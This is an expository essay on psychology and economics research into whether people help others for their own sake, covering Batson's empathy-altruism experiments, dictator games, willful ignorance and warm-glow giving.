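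Batson's group found the same pattern in several more experiments, using other ways of producing concern and other people in need. The one exception, which they had predicted, came when they told students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a lot of concern then tended to leave if they could. Batson's explanation is that they still wanted to help but wanted even more to avoid the pain. That is plausible, but an egoist would have predicted the same result, so it isn't evidence for altruism. At most it shows that the concern people feel for a stranger on a screen is easily outweighed.

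A better egoist reply to the main result is that leaving the room may not end the distress. If you left your mother in agony, you would keep thinking about her, and you would know that beforehand. Perhaps the students who felt for Elaine expected her to stay on their minds, and took the shocks because it was the only way to stop thinking about her. If so, Batson's escape was easy only for people who didn't much care. Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this objection in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to put the sufferer out of their minds. Those who felt concern still helped more than those who didn't, even when they expected to stop thinking about the sufferer once they left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the wish to relieve one's own distress is a poor explanation of what people did in situations like these.

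### Disapproval and guilt

The people who watched Elaine knew that the experimenter was waiting for their answer, so some may have helped her only because refusing to help somebody pitiable looks bad. Jim Fultz, Batson and their colleagues (1986) therefore tried to design a study in which nobody would find out if a participant refused.

Students read confidential notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from another state who was very lonely and hoping to find a friend. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how Janet felt, and asked the rest to be objective and attend to how she got her message across. The students then had an unexpected chance to spend time with Janet by joining a study of long-term relationships. Half knew that Janet and the experimenter would find out if they said no. The other half received the notes in a sealed envelope, and nobody else would read them.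 These students sent their answer in another sealed envelope to a professor who didn't know that Janet needed a friend. If they said no, Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them.

The students offered time on a scale from 0 (no meeting) to 4 (more than ten hours). Those who had imagined Janet's feelings offered about one point more than those who had tried to be objective, and the gap was much the same in secret as in public. So fear of disapproval doesn't explain why the students who felt for Janet offered more. It may still explain much other help, as experiments on giving under social pressure suggest. This study was also small, with about eight students in each condition.

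Keeping a person's choice secret doesn't remove any guilt they would feel for not helping. The writer Bernard Mandeville argued in the early eighteenth century that a man who snatches a baby from the fire does only himself a favour, because he would have suffered if he had let it fall. Experimenters can't remove a person's conscience, but they can offer an excuse for not helping, and Batson's group tried three such excuses.

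In one study, people saw a pledge form on which either five or only two of the previous seven people had agreed to help. When most others had refused, people who felt little concern refused more often, but those who felt a lot of concern helped just as much as when most had agreed. In another study, people could work on a task that won them raffle tickets for a $30 prize, on one that spared somebody else electric shocks, or on both. Some of them also learned that one task used numbers and the other used letters, and that most people preferred whichever kind went with the raffle. This gave anyone who wanted the prize an excuse, because she could tell herself she just liked that kind of task better. Again, the excuse made no difference to people who felt a lot of concern.

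The third excuse was a qualifying test that people had to pass before they could take another person's shocks. Some heard that most students passed it, and others that most students failed. Few would blame someone for failing a test that most people fail, so a person who only wanted a clear conscience could volunteer and then not try very hard. When they thought the test was difficult, people who felt little concern did worse on it, while those who felt a lot of concern did better, as if they were trying harder because they wanted to pass.

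These studies would miss people who expect to punish themselves for every failure to help, whatever the circumstances. Batson and Shaw admit that no experiment could give such people an excuse they would accept, but think they are rare, since most of us are quick to overlook our own failures when we have a decent excuse. That seems right in general, though it may be less true of someone who has just been imagining how a lonely girl feels.

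### Pride, shared joy and a better mood

Other egoists point to what helpers gain rather than what they avoid, such as the pleasure of having been the one who helped. Somebody who wants that pleasure should be disappointed if the trouble clears up without her. Batson's group led people to expect that they could spare another person some electric shocks, without risk or sacrifice. Half of them then learned that they wouldn't have the opportunity. Some people in each half also learned that, by chance, the other person would no longer get any shocks. Among people who felt a lot of concern, moods improved whenever the threat had gone, whether or not they had removed it themselves, just as the sister is glad when the nurse next door offers to take her brother to the hospital.

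In another study, people decided whether to help a young woman who had lost her parents in a car crash and was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister from being adopted. While deciding, they named the colours of printed words as quickly as they could. People name a word's colour more slowly if the word is connected with something on their minds. Among those who felt a lot of concern, people who were slower on words such as LOSS and ADOPT were more likely to help. Those who were slower on PROUD and PRAISE, or on GUILT and SHAME, were not. This evidence is indirect, because someone can want praise without thinking of the word, but it agrees with the rest of the evidence.

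In 1989, Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed a nicer form of egoism, in which people who feel concern help in order to share the other person's happiness when things get better. Such a helper would be just as pleased if somebody else had done the work, so the cancelled shocks aren't evidence against this view. But she would need to find out how things went, so in their experiment, people who felt more concern should have helped more only when they expected to hear the outcome. The planned analysis didn't show this. A check suggested that the instructions had failed to produce the intended difference in concern, so the three psychologists regrouped people by what they said they felt, and the predicted pattern then appeared. Batson and Shaw doubt that measure and reasonably conclude that the experiment doesn't settle much.

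Batson's group tried another approach in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). People heard from someone in need, then chose between hearing an update on her and hearing an interview with somebody else. Before choosing, they were told that the chance of her being substantially better by the time of the update was 20%, 50% or 80%. Someone seeking shared joy should want the update much more at 80% than at 20%, when the news would probably be sad. People who felt a lot of concern chose the update more often than others, and their interest didn't rise steadily with the odds. There was a hint of a rise among people who felt little concern. A defender of egoism could still say that the concerned people wanted to end their suspense, which is as bad at 20% as at 80%. That may be true, but people don't usually feel suspense about someone unless they already care what happens to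 her.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini suggested a simpler explanation, that feeling for someone who is suffering makes people sad and they help to cheer themselves up. If so, they should help less when something else will cheer them up. Cialdini and his colleagues claimed support for this in 1987, but their procedure may also have distracted people from the person in need. A cleaner test is to tell people that something pleasant is coming whether or not they help. Mark Schaller and Cialdini ran such a test in 1988 and again claimed support, though they admitted that it was weak. Batson's group ran two in 1989, one with electric shocks and one with the orphaned family, and found that people who felt concern still helped more than others when they expected to cheer up anyway.

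Batson and Shaw think Cialdini was probably wrong but allow that they may be mistaken. The 1990 experiment with the two problems also seems to me to count against him, since a person who only wants to cheer herself up has no reason to care which problem she solves.

### Feeling at one with the other person

In 1997 Cialdini and his colleagues raised a different doubt, about whom the helper is trying to benefit. People who are close to someone, or who imagine her point of view, may stop distinguishing clearly between her and themselves. The psychologist Melvin Lerner had already put this unkindly, saying that our compassion for victims is really for "our own sweet, innocent selves". Batson concedes that if the helper no longer distinguishes herself from the other person, it makes no sense to ask which of the two she wanted to benefit.

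Cialdini's group measured this feeling of oneness in two ways. People looked at seven drawings of two circles, each with more overlap than the last, and picked the one that best showed their relationship with the person in need. They also rated to what extent they would call the two of them "we". In three studies, these answers seemed to account for the help people offered, and concern seemed to add nothing. Batson's group objected to some of the methods, ran two experiments without those problems, and found that concern again made a clear difference.

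Even if Cialdini was right about the numbers, they don't show that people who help someone they feel close to are acting for themselves. A woman of thirty who saves for her old age is acting for herself, because she is the one who will spend the money at seventy, but two friends who have everything in common are still two people. Drawing overlapping circles shows that someone feels close or similar to another person, and gives no reason to think she has mistaken that person for herself. May points out that anyone who believed she existed in two separate bodies would be deluded. The students who agreed to swap places with Elaine can't have been confused in this way, since swapping would have been pointless if they and Elaine were the same person. A sense of "we" may well explain why people come to care about someone, but they may still want that person's good for its own sake.

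### The egoist's next explanation

Batson's case for altruism works by eliminating egoistic explanations, so it succeeds only if he has considered all of them. Sober and Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that his experiments had ruled out several egoistic explanations but not egoism itself, because a defender of egoism can always propose a subtler one. She might say, for example, that people want an inner satisfaction that comes only from the other person's really being better off, so no experimenter can offer it separately.

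Sober and Wilson therefore gave up on the experiments and argued from evolution. If a parent looks after her child only because she expects to feel bad otherwise, her care depends on the child's need causing the right feeling every time, and on her believing that helping will relieve it. A parent who simply wants the child to be well doesn't depend on either, so they argued that natural selection should have favoured her, or at least a parent with both motives. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the first parent's care might be just as reliable if experience can't easily shake her belief. Neither side can point to data, and the argument is about parents, so we would learn little about Elaine from it even if it succeeded.

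May defended the experiments instead. He argued that one of the strongest explanations Sober and Wilson had left open to the egoist isn't really egoistic, because it relies on desires like wanting to be the one who comforts a friend. If people ultimately want to stand in such a relation to someone else, that other person is part of what they ultimately want, and the desire is no longer clearly self-interested.

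May's reply doesn't work against an egoist who claims that people ultimately want only feelings. If the egoist says that people want a private satisfaction they can get only by really helping, she predicts exactly what Batson predicts, and no experiment of this kind will ever refute her. But she has then given up the implication that made egoism seem worth arguing about, that people would stop helping if they could have the reward without the trouble. People who feel concern have kept helping even when they could escape, when nobody would know, when they had a good excuse not to help, and when they could feel better without helping.

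The difference might still matter to Turner. An all-powerful brother who wanted only to stop worrying about him could simply remove the worry, which would be much less work than making Turner happy. He would have no reason to do that if he wanted Turner to be happy. The closest thing to a test is a 2009 experiment by Stocks and his colleagues, in which people helped a sufferer even when they could expect to stop thinking about that person. The experiment involved only a small favour and ordinary forgetting, but its result is the one Turner would hope for.

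### Larger studies

Most of these experiments date from the 1980s and 1990s and used a few dozen students each. Many social psychology findings from that period failed to replicate when other people repeated the experiments with larger samples, so it is fair to ask whether Batson's have been replicated.

The link between concern and helping has held up well in testing. *Digital Altruists* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) tested it in a preregistered online study of 680 people and described the results as "unambiguously supportive", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes.

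Batson's usual way of producing concern has turned out to work differently from how most people thought. In many of his experiments, including the one with Janet, one group is told to imagine how the other person feels and another is told to stay objective. The first group reports more concern, and for decades psychologists took this to mean that imagining somebody's feelings raises it. But the instruction to stay objective may have lowered concern in the second group, so a third group with no instructions is needed to separate the two effects.

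*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers, some of which included a group given no instructions. Telling people to stay objective lowered their concern by 0.45 standard deviations compared with giving them no instructions. Telling them to imagine the other person's feelings raised it by only 0.08, which could easily be chance. In the 2018 internet study, people given no instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, while people who tried to be objective still averaged 5.07.

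How far to trust these figures depends on how many disappointing studies were never published. McAuliffe and colleagues found evidence that suggests a problem in the most common comparison, between imagining and staying objective. Only 43 of its 107 results came from studies large enough to have a good chance of detecting a typical effect, yet 90 of the 107 were statistically significant, which is more than studies of that size should produce. The uncorrected average effect was 0.68 of a standard deviation, but methods that try to correct for missing studies gave estimates from 0.05 to 0.68. For the comparison between staying objective and receiving no instructions, the corrected estimates were closer together and mostly of a fair size. However, one of the strictest methods found no reliable effect in any of the comparisons.

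If the averages are roughly right, Batson's "high empathy" groups were mostly people responding as they normally would, and his "low empathy" groups were people holding themselves back. That gives some support to the view that people ordinarily care, at least about one person in trouble who isn't an enemy. But it also weakens the experiments that used these instructions. A student told to stay detached may offer Janet less time because she feels less for her, or just because she gathers that the experimenter doesn't want her to get involved. The original Elaine experiment avoids this problem because it relied on how similar Elaine seemed, not on instructions.

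In 2024 researchers published a preregistered repeat of the Janet experiment with 280 students. They followed the original procedure closely, but they included men, who read a note from "Mark", and let people offer anything from zero to ten hours. Students told to imagine how Janet or Mark felt reported slightly more concern, by about a third of a point, than those told to be objective. But they didn't offer noticeably more time. When the choice was secret, they offered about 9% more hours, with an uncertainty range from roughly 30% fewer to 70% more. Making the choice public had no clear effect on the hours either.

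The replication failed to reproduce the effect that Fultz and Batson had found in a much smaller group, but it is too imprecise to show that there is no effect. Also, a shift of only a third of a point in concern would probably make little difference to helping, even if concern works just as Batson thinks.

Among students who chose in secret, each extra point of reported concern went with about 36% more hours volunteered. The link was no stronger, and if anything weaker, when others would know, though it should have been stronger if people who felt concern were mainly afraid of looking bad. Students' personal distress did not predict how many hours they volunteered. Batson would predict all of this, but these results are correlational. Students who report a lot of concern may also be friendlier or less busy, for example, and that might be why they volunteered. The experimenters assigned the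 instructions at random to rule out such explanations, but the instructions had no detectable effect on helping.

### Motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the 2025 revision of its entry, credits Batson with a strong case against many forms of egoism. It does not conclude that people are sometimes altruistic, because one egoistic explanation has not been properly tested and several other explanations that are not egoistic have hardly been studied.

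The egoistic explanation is fear of God. Sealed envelopes can hide a refusal from Janet and the professor, but many people believe in a God who would know about it, wants them to help others and may punish them if they don't. If they also think God minds more when they feel pity and do nothing, they will behave just like Batson's altruists. Comparing believers with unbelievers would be one way to test this explanation. Batson has studied religious people for other reasons, and concluded that people who are religious in either of two common ways help more, but from selfish motives.

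Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-old children will cross a room, without being asked, to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped. They will leave a new toy or climb over obstacles to do it, whether or not a parent is there. Some evidence suggests that rewarding them makes them less inclined to help later. Children this young are unlikely to be helping out of fear of divine punishment, and managing a reputation seems to come later in childhood, so that explanation is less likely too. But they may have learned from earlier praise that helping brings rewards, and nobody has tested them against rival explanations as thoroughly as Batson tested his students.

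People may also help out of habit. If helping has often benefited a person in the past, she may go on doing it when there is nothing to gain, without any particular goal in mind. Egoism would then be false in her case, but her motive wouldn't be altruistic either. Habit might explain why someone always holds the door. It is a less convincing explanation of why students agree to take electric shocks for a stranger, since few of them can have done that before.

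The most serious alternative is the wish to uphold a moral principle, which Batson calls principlism. He wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence for or against it. The encyclopedia entry broadens this alternative to include every rule that people learn from their culture and come to follow for its own sake. A rule such as "look after your own" would explain why students took Elaine's place when she seemed like them, and it would still apply when they were free to leave.

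The 2024 repeat of the Janet experiment gives this alternative some support. Students also rated how far they agreed that people should help those in need. Among those who chose in secret, each extra point of agreement went with about two and a half times as many hours offered. When others would know, agreement made almost no difference, apparently because students who didn't much believe in the principle then offered more as well. This too is only a correlation, and because the researchers analysed principle and concern separately, we can't tell whether one explains the other. Some students may have offered their time because Janet was lonely, and others because they believed that one should be kind to lonely people. If Janet had turned out to prefer being left alone, students who wanted her to be happy would have had a reason to leave her alone, but some of those acting on the principle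 might have kept calling.

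## What remains of kindness when image, pressure and excuses are removed

Batson asked whether people ever help for the other person's sake. Economists have asked how much each motive contributes, and they can put figures on the answer because they mostly study gifts of money. They remove one reason for giving at a time and measure how much less people give.

A theory by the economist Roland Bénabou and his colleagues, which *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* uses to interpret an experiment, separates the direct benefits of a generous act from what the act does for the giver's image. Roughly:

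value of giving = (how much she cares × what the other gains) + gain to her image − what it costs her

Someone who cares nothing for other people will still give if looking generous is worth more to her than the money. She may also want to look generous to herself. In the theory, it is as if each person had a later self who remembers what she did better than why she did it, and decides from that what sort of person she is.

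### Dividing money with a stranger

In a dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran an early version in 1986, in which students imagined dividing $20 either evenly or $18 to $2 in their own favour. Three-quarters chose the even split. People are less generous with real money. Christoph Engel combined 616 sets of results in *Dictator games* (2011) and found that dictators gave away 28% on average. Just over a third gave nothing, about one in six split the money equally, and about one in twenty gave it all.

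Since a selfish dictator would keep everything, many economists took these results as proof that people care about fairness or about each other. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this interpretation by changing what dictators were allowed to do. In his basic game, both students received $5, and the dictator received another $5 that she could share. In two other versions, she could also take up to $1 or up to $5 from the other student. In a final version, both students had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

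| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something | Average result for the other student |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | gained $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | lost $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 6% | lost $1.00 |

The number of students who gave money fell by half when List added the option of taking a dollar from the other student. Yet a student who would rather give a dollar than keep it should still prefer giving it when she could also take one. List suggests that students infer what people expect of them from the options they are given. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous option, but quite decent when a student could have taken the other student's money.

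Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found much the same in a study that predates List's, and thought that the giving might be an artefact of the experiments. Engel found that the option to take made no reliable difference. But according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-analysed his data in 2014 and confirmed his other results but found that the option matters a good deal.

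The newest version of the experiment gives some direct support to List's explanation. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) asked dictators in the Czech city of Brno what they thought the other person expected. When dictators could only give, they thought the other person expected to gain about €1 on average. When they could also take, they thought the other person expected to lose about 70 cents. With taking allowed, the share who gave something fell from 64% to 42%, but the share who chose the most selfish option available barely changed, from 36% to 32%. Roughly a third of dictators therefore seem to have wanted as much as they could get under either set of rules, while the others adjusted to what seemed normal.

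Abraham and Krčál also tested whether people behave more steadily when, as in real life, the person who might receive help first decides whether to ask for it. When recipients could choose whether to enter the game, the option to take reduced the share of givers only from 50% to 43%. Giving may be more stable in this setting, but with 144 dictators in all, the difference between the drops with and without that choice could easily be due to chance.

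In all these experiments, people know that a researcher will see the choices made. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided this at bus stops in Las Vegas, where a man who appeared to be leaving town gave casino chips to someone waiting while another stranger stood nearby. Nobody who thought the encounter was ordinary shared the chips, even when the man mentioned that they could. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a commentary on the study, concludes that if the method is sound, people give in dictator games entirely because they know they are in an experiment, though it warns against drawing strong conclusions from one study in one place. People who find lost wallets often behave much better, even though they have no idea that anyone is testing them.

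The dictator game is also an odd way to test for the motive that Batson studied. The other student has just received $5 and, as far as anyone knows, isn't in need. Batson's hypothesis is about what people do when they feel for somebody in need, so it doesn't predict that they will give money to a stranger who isn't. The results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed taste for equal shares, but we can learn much less from them about the sister and her brother.

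In List's experiment, two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took when the money was earned, though they could have taken $5 from someone they would never meet. When the money was a windfall, at least half took $4.50 or more. Most people evidently felt that they shouldn't take what somebody else had worked for. They may have been following a rule about property rather than thinking of the other student, but they gave up money to follow it.

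### Avoiding the request

Some people give because they find it hard to refuse someone in person. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier measured this in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), for which fundraisers went door to door in the Chicago suburbs. Some households found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, announcing the hour of the visit. Someone who likes giving would try to be at home, while someone who gives only because she hates saying no would go out or not answer the door.

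The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it also included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, and most of the lost gifts were below $10. The economists estimated that refusing a fundraiser in person felt about as bad as losing $3.80 when the charity was local, and $1.40 when it was from another state. They also estimated that the campaign left the people it visited worse off on average, even after counting the pleasure of those who were glad to give. Still, more than half of the giving remained when people could easily avoid it, and larger gifts declined least.

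In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman worked with the Salvation Army to put bell-ringers with collecting kettles at one or both entrances of a supermarket near Boston before Christmas. The ringers either just rang or also said "please give". Speaking raised the number of gifts by more than half. But when only one entrance had a ringer who spoke, about a third of the shoppers who would normally have used it went in by another door. Shoppers rarely avoided a silent ringer, so they were avoiding the request rather than the chance to give.

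Some people will even pay to avoid deciding whether to share, as Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes showed in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006). Students who were about to divide $10 with a stranger could instead take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game. Staying was the better choice both for a selfish student, who could keep all $10, and for a generous one, who could keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet about a third took the $9 and left. Hardly anyone did so in a version where the stranger would never have learned about the game anyway. Those who left seem to have wanted only to avoid letting down someone who was expecting something.

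### The button that shows what the other person gets

A person can also avoid finding out that there is anything to feel bad about. In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, gave students a choice between two options, A and B. The payoffs depended on which of two games they were in:

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the other | $6 for her, $5 for the other |
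| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the other | $5 for her, $1 for the other |

In the open version of the experiment, each student saw that she was in the game on the left, where she could raise the other person's payment from $1 to $5 by giving up a dollar. Of these students, 74% chose B, the fair option.

In the hidden version, she knew both games and that a coin flip had picked one of them, but not which. She could see that A would pay her $6 and B $5, but the other person's payments were covered up. She could uncover them for free by clicking a button. A student who would have chosen B in the open version had good reason to click, because A was better for both people in one game and mean in the other.

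About half of the students didn't click. Among all students whose interests conflicted with the other person's, only 37% chose B, half the rate in the open version. Of those who clicked and found the conflict, 75% chose B, about the same rate as in the open version. Every student who had a conflict but left the payments covered took the $6.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, pointed out that clicking to reveal the other person's payments took a little effort and delayed the student's own payment. People also tend to judge harm caused by failing to act less harshly than harm caused by acting, so leaving a button alone may feel more innocent than refusing to look. Larson and Capra therefore gave each dictator two folders, one marked to reveal the other person's payments and one marked not to, and had them open one. Dictators took their cash from envelopes inside, so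 even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. The share choosing fairly fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% opened the folder that didn't reveal the payments. These percentages come from only about nine dictators in each group.

In the original experiment, when the two people's interests agreed, 19% of the students chose B, which was worse for both of them. No theory of excuses explains that choice, and it is hard to think of a kind or selfish motive for it. The students who made it probably weren't paying close attention.

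### How much of the ignorance is an excuse

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the experiments of this type, with 6,531 participants in total. On average, 40% of people avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone was informed. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, which two of the researchers wrote for Scientific American, reports that 55% chose generously when the consequences were in plain view and 39% when they could avoid learning them. This drop is smaller than in the first experiment, but still large.

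The two researchers think at least some of the ignorance is deliberate. Their main evidence is that people who chose to look were about seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were simply shown the payments. They argue that the two groups would have behaved alike if people failed to look only because they were confused or lazy.

That rules out pure confusion, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted an excuse. People who plan to take the $6 regardless have no use for the information, so they may skip it. Those who look would then be more generous than average, even if nobody wanted an excuse. But people who always take the $6 don't account for the fall in generosity, because they take it in both versions. The fall must come from people who would have been generous if they had known, and who didn't look either because not knowing suited them or because they weren't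 paying attention.

To separate concern about image from other reasons for avoiding information, Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, had some people make the same choice on behalf of two strangers. One stranger got the payments that would normally go to the decider, and the other stranger's payments were hidden. The decider could gain nothing, so she had no selfishness to conceal. In the first of their six studies, 67% avoided learning the hidden payments when their own money was at stake, and 55% still did when it wasn't. Exley and Kessler attribute only this difference to concern about image. It accounts for 19% of the avoidance in that study and between 14% and 34% across all six.

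To test whether people ignore the information only because none of the money is theirs, Exley and Kessler ran another version in which the decider received both payments herself. Even so, 55% didn't click to find out which option paid them more. Only a few dimes were at stake, but these people had no need of an excuse for ignoring their own money. And when people with the usual conflict of interest had to say whether they wanted the information before choosing, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%. Larson and Capra also required an active choice and still saw about half their dictators avoid the information, but Exley and Kessler had ten times as many participants in this comparison alone, so their figure deserves more weight.

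Comparing different groups of people can't reveal who is making excuses. tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed 878 people through several such choices over about ten days, with charities as the recipients. When they compared what each person did with the payments visible and with the payments hidden, they found that:

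- 61% were generous both times
- 19% were selfish both times
- 17% were generous only when the payments were visible
- 3% were generous only when the payments were hidden

The last group shows that people sometimes just change their minds or press the wrong thing, and some of the 17% probably did too. About a quarter of the 17% had looked at the payments in the hidden version and still chosen selfishly.

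The three psychologists also grouped the decisions not to look by how the same person behaved in other choices. About 41% came from people who avoided information only when their own money was at stake, as someone looking for an excuse would. Another 33% came from people who never looked, even when one option was plainly better and cost them nothing, which suggests inattention. And 19% came from people who avoided every choice that required somebody to make a sacrifice, including choices between two charities, so they may simply dislike weighing one party against another. Many of the people in the 41% group took the larger payment even when they could see the consequences, so they may not have needed an excuse. Without them, the figure is 21%.

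These estimates are rough, because only 23% of people in this study avoided the information when their own money was at stake, far fewer than usual, and because those who dropped out were less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed. But they match Exley and Kessler's finding that excuse-seeking is real and accounts for a minority of the ignorance. The people most prone to it scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on a standard measure of concern for others, as one would expect if they cared somewhat and also wanted the money.

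### The coin that favours its owner

Batson, a leading defender of the existence of altruism, has also produced unflattering evidence about people who want to seem fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) describes experiments in which he and his colleagues had each student assign two tasks, one to herself and one to a person she would never meet. One task earned raffle tickets, while the other was dull and earned nothing. The other person would think the assignment was random. Most students gave themselves the task with the raffle tickets, though hardly any said afterwards that this was the most moral choice.

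Batson's group then gave students a coin and mentioned that most people thought flipping it was the fairest way to decide. Half of the students, ten in all, flipped it, and nine of them assigned themselves the good task. A fair coin would favour the person flipping it that often in only about one in a hundred such experiments, so some of them must have flipped again or decided afterwards what heads had meant. In a later experiment, labelling the sides of the coin didn't stop this, but seating the students in front of a mirror did. Those who flipped the coin there gave the other person the good task half of the time.

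Batson calls the motive moral hypocrisy, meaning the desire to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. Since no one else was going to know, the students who flipped the coin and ignored the result seem to have wanted to be able to tell themselves that they had been fair.

This result counts against the idea that people mostly help out of principle, because a student who wanted fairness for its own sake would have followed the coin flip. It counts less against the idea that people help out of concern, because these students had no particular reason to feel concerned about an unseen person who at worst faced a boring half-hour. The groups were as small as in Batson's other early work, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

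### Why look away?

Dana and his colleagues took the results with hidden payments as evidence that much generosity is for show. If people wanted the other person to have $5, they would find out how to make that happen. Instead, many give when they have no decent alternative and stop when they get one. The supermarket shoppers, the students who paid a dollar to leave and the students with the coin all fit this account. On this view, people don't want to be the sort of person who takes $6 and leaves somebody else with $1, but they would rather avoid finding out what the other person gets than give up the money.

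But someone who cared nothing for the other person would have no reason to avoid the figures. She could read them, take the $6 and enjoy it. A woman who crosses the road to avoid a beggar may do so because she expects that seeing his face up close would make her feel sympathy and give him something.

Laura Shaw, Batson and Matthew Todd tested this in *Empathy Avoidance* (1994). Participants could choose to hear either an emotional or a more factual appeal for a homeless man. Those who knew they would then be asked for a good deal of their time were less likely to choose the emotional version than those who expected an easy request or none. Andreoni and his colleagues explain the supermarket results in the same way. They think shoppers knew that a spoken request would arouse their sympathy and make them want to give, so they used the other door to keep their money.

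People may avoid information about a person they might have to help because they want to protect their image or because they fear their own sympathy. It is difficult to design an experiment that separates these explanations, and Exley and Kessler's doesn't. When they removed the decider's own money from the choice, they removed her reason to protect her image, but also any reason to fear that sympathy would lead her to give up a dollar. So the share of avoidance that they attribute to image may include some people who feared their own sympathy. The mirror result is evidence against the sympathy explanation, since seeing one's own face reveals nothing new about the other person's situation. The supermarket result is ambiguous, because a spoken request makes refusing more embarrassing and the need more vivid.

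I suspect that both motives are at work, often in the same person. The recipient gets $1 either way, but the motive matters a great deal for predicting what someone will do when they find out. A person who only wants to look good will resent the news and look for another excuse, whereas someone who was hiding from her own sympathy will probably help. In the first wiggle-room experiment, three-quarters of those who clicked and found a conflict chose fairly, but they had chosen to look, so we can't assume that the others would have done the same.

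Either way, avoiding information makes concern harder to correct. The father who gave up on medical school for his daughter did so only because he let himself notice that she was miserable. A father who has paid for three years may prefer not to ask how she is enjoying it. He isn't necessarily a hypocrite, since he may love her and know that her answer would oblige him to act.

### Warm glow

Economists have their own version of the dispute between Butler and the egoists. In 1990 Andreoni proposed that people who give to charity may care about two things, the good that the charity does and the satisfaction of having contributed, which he called warm glow. In his model a donor gets utility from three quantities:

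U(x, G, g)

Here x is what she has left to spend on herself, g is her own gift, and G is everything the charity receives, including her gift. Someone who cares only about x and G is a pure altruist in this model, since she wants the need met and doesn't mind who meets it. Someone who cares only about x and g wants the glow and doesn't care what other people give. Andreoni called people who care about all three "impure altruists".

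The model makes a testable prediction. Suppose a woman has $46, and a child whose home has burned down will receive $4 from a foundation. She gives $20, so the child gets $24 and she keeps $26. Now take $6 from her and add it to the foundation's contribution. She has $40, and the child has $10 before she gives anything. They still have $50 between them, so if she cares only about x and G, she still prefers $26 for herself and $24 for the child. She therefore cuts her gift to $14, exactly offsetting the foundation's extra $6. Economists call this complete crowding out. If she cares only about the glow, the foundation's money doesn't affect her choice, and she cuts her gift only a little because she is $6 poorer.

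Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie ran almost exactly this experiment in *Why Do People Give?* (2017). Each participant was paired with one real child whose family had lost their home to a fire, and could give money to buy the child books. The only other donor of books to that child was a foundation, which gave an amount set in advance. The economists varied the foundation's gift and the participant's own money. They did this both when the foundation gave little and when it gave a lot, because an impure altruist should respond differently in the two cases. When the foundation gives more, the child needs less, so another dollar from the participant does less good. The glow from giving that dollar stays the same, so it should account for more of her giving.

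When the foundation gave little, taking $6 from the participant and adding it to the foundation's gift reduced the participant's own gift by nearly $6. When the foundation already gave a lot, the same change reduced it by roughly four-fifths of that amount. So warm glow was present but weak, and most of the giving depended on how much the child would end up with. This is striking because people seemed to be giving for show in so many other experiments. An obvious difference is that these participants knew of one particular child who had lost her home, while List's dictators knew only that there was a student in another room.

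An economist's pure altruist need not have an altruistic motive. A donor might want the child to have $24 worth of books because she expects to be troubled by the thought of a child with fewer. But her satisfaction would still depend on how the child fared rather than on her own part in it, unlike that of the students who were pleased with themselves for flipping a coin.

### How mixed motives look to other people

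People often give less credit to someone who does good and profits from it than to someone who only makes a profit. George Newman and Daylian Cain discovered this in 2014 and called it tainted altruism. In *The tainted altruism effect* (2022), Alcala, Johnson and colleagues repeated two of their experiments with 501 Americans.

Participants read about Frank Mulberry, who owns a chain of department stores. In one version he gave several million dollars to a children's hospital because he knew the publicity would bring in customers. In the other he spent the same amount on advertising for the same reason. Participants rated how ethical and likeable he was and how much they approved, on a scale from 1 to 9. The ratings averaged 6.76 for the advertiser and 5.28 for the donor. People even thought the advertiser, who gave the hospital nothing, had come closer to acting as altruistically as he could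 have.

The result reversed when readers learned what else he could have done with the money. Readers rated the donor 6.56 after learning that he could have bought advertising, which would not have helped the hospital. The advertiser's rating fell to 5.58 when readers learned that he could have helped a charity and gained just as much publicity. People seem to compare a donor with a better donor, and an advertiser with other advertisers, unless somebody suggests a different comparison.

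They also rated the donor as more deceptive (5.06 against 3.36). They may have felt that he was passing off a business decision as kindness, although the story doesn't describe him telling anyone why he gave. In the second experiment, people imagined hiring a fundraiser who kept a percentage of what he raised. Those who imagined running a charity rated him as less moral than those who imagined running a company did, and more of them rejected him in favor of someone who would have raised less for their cause.

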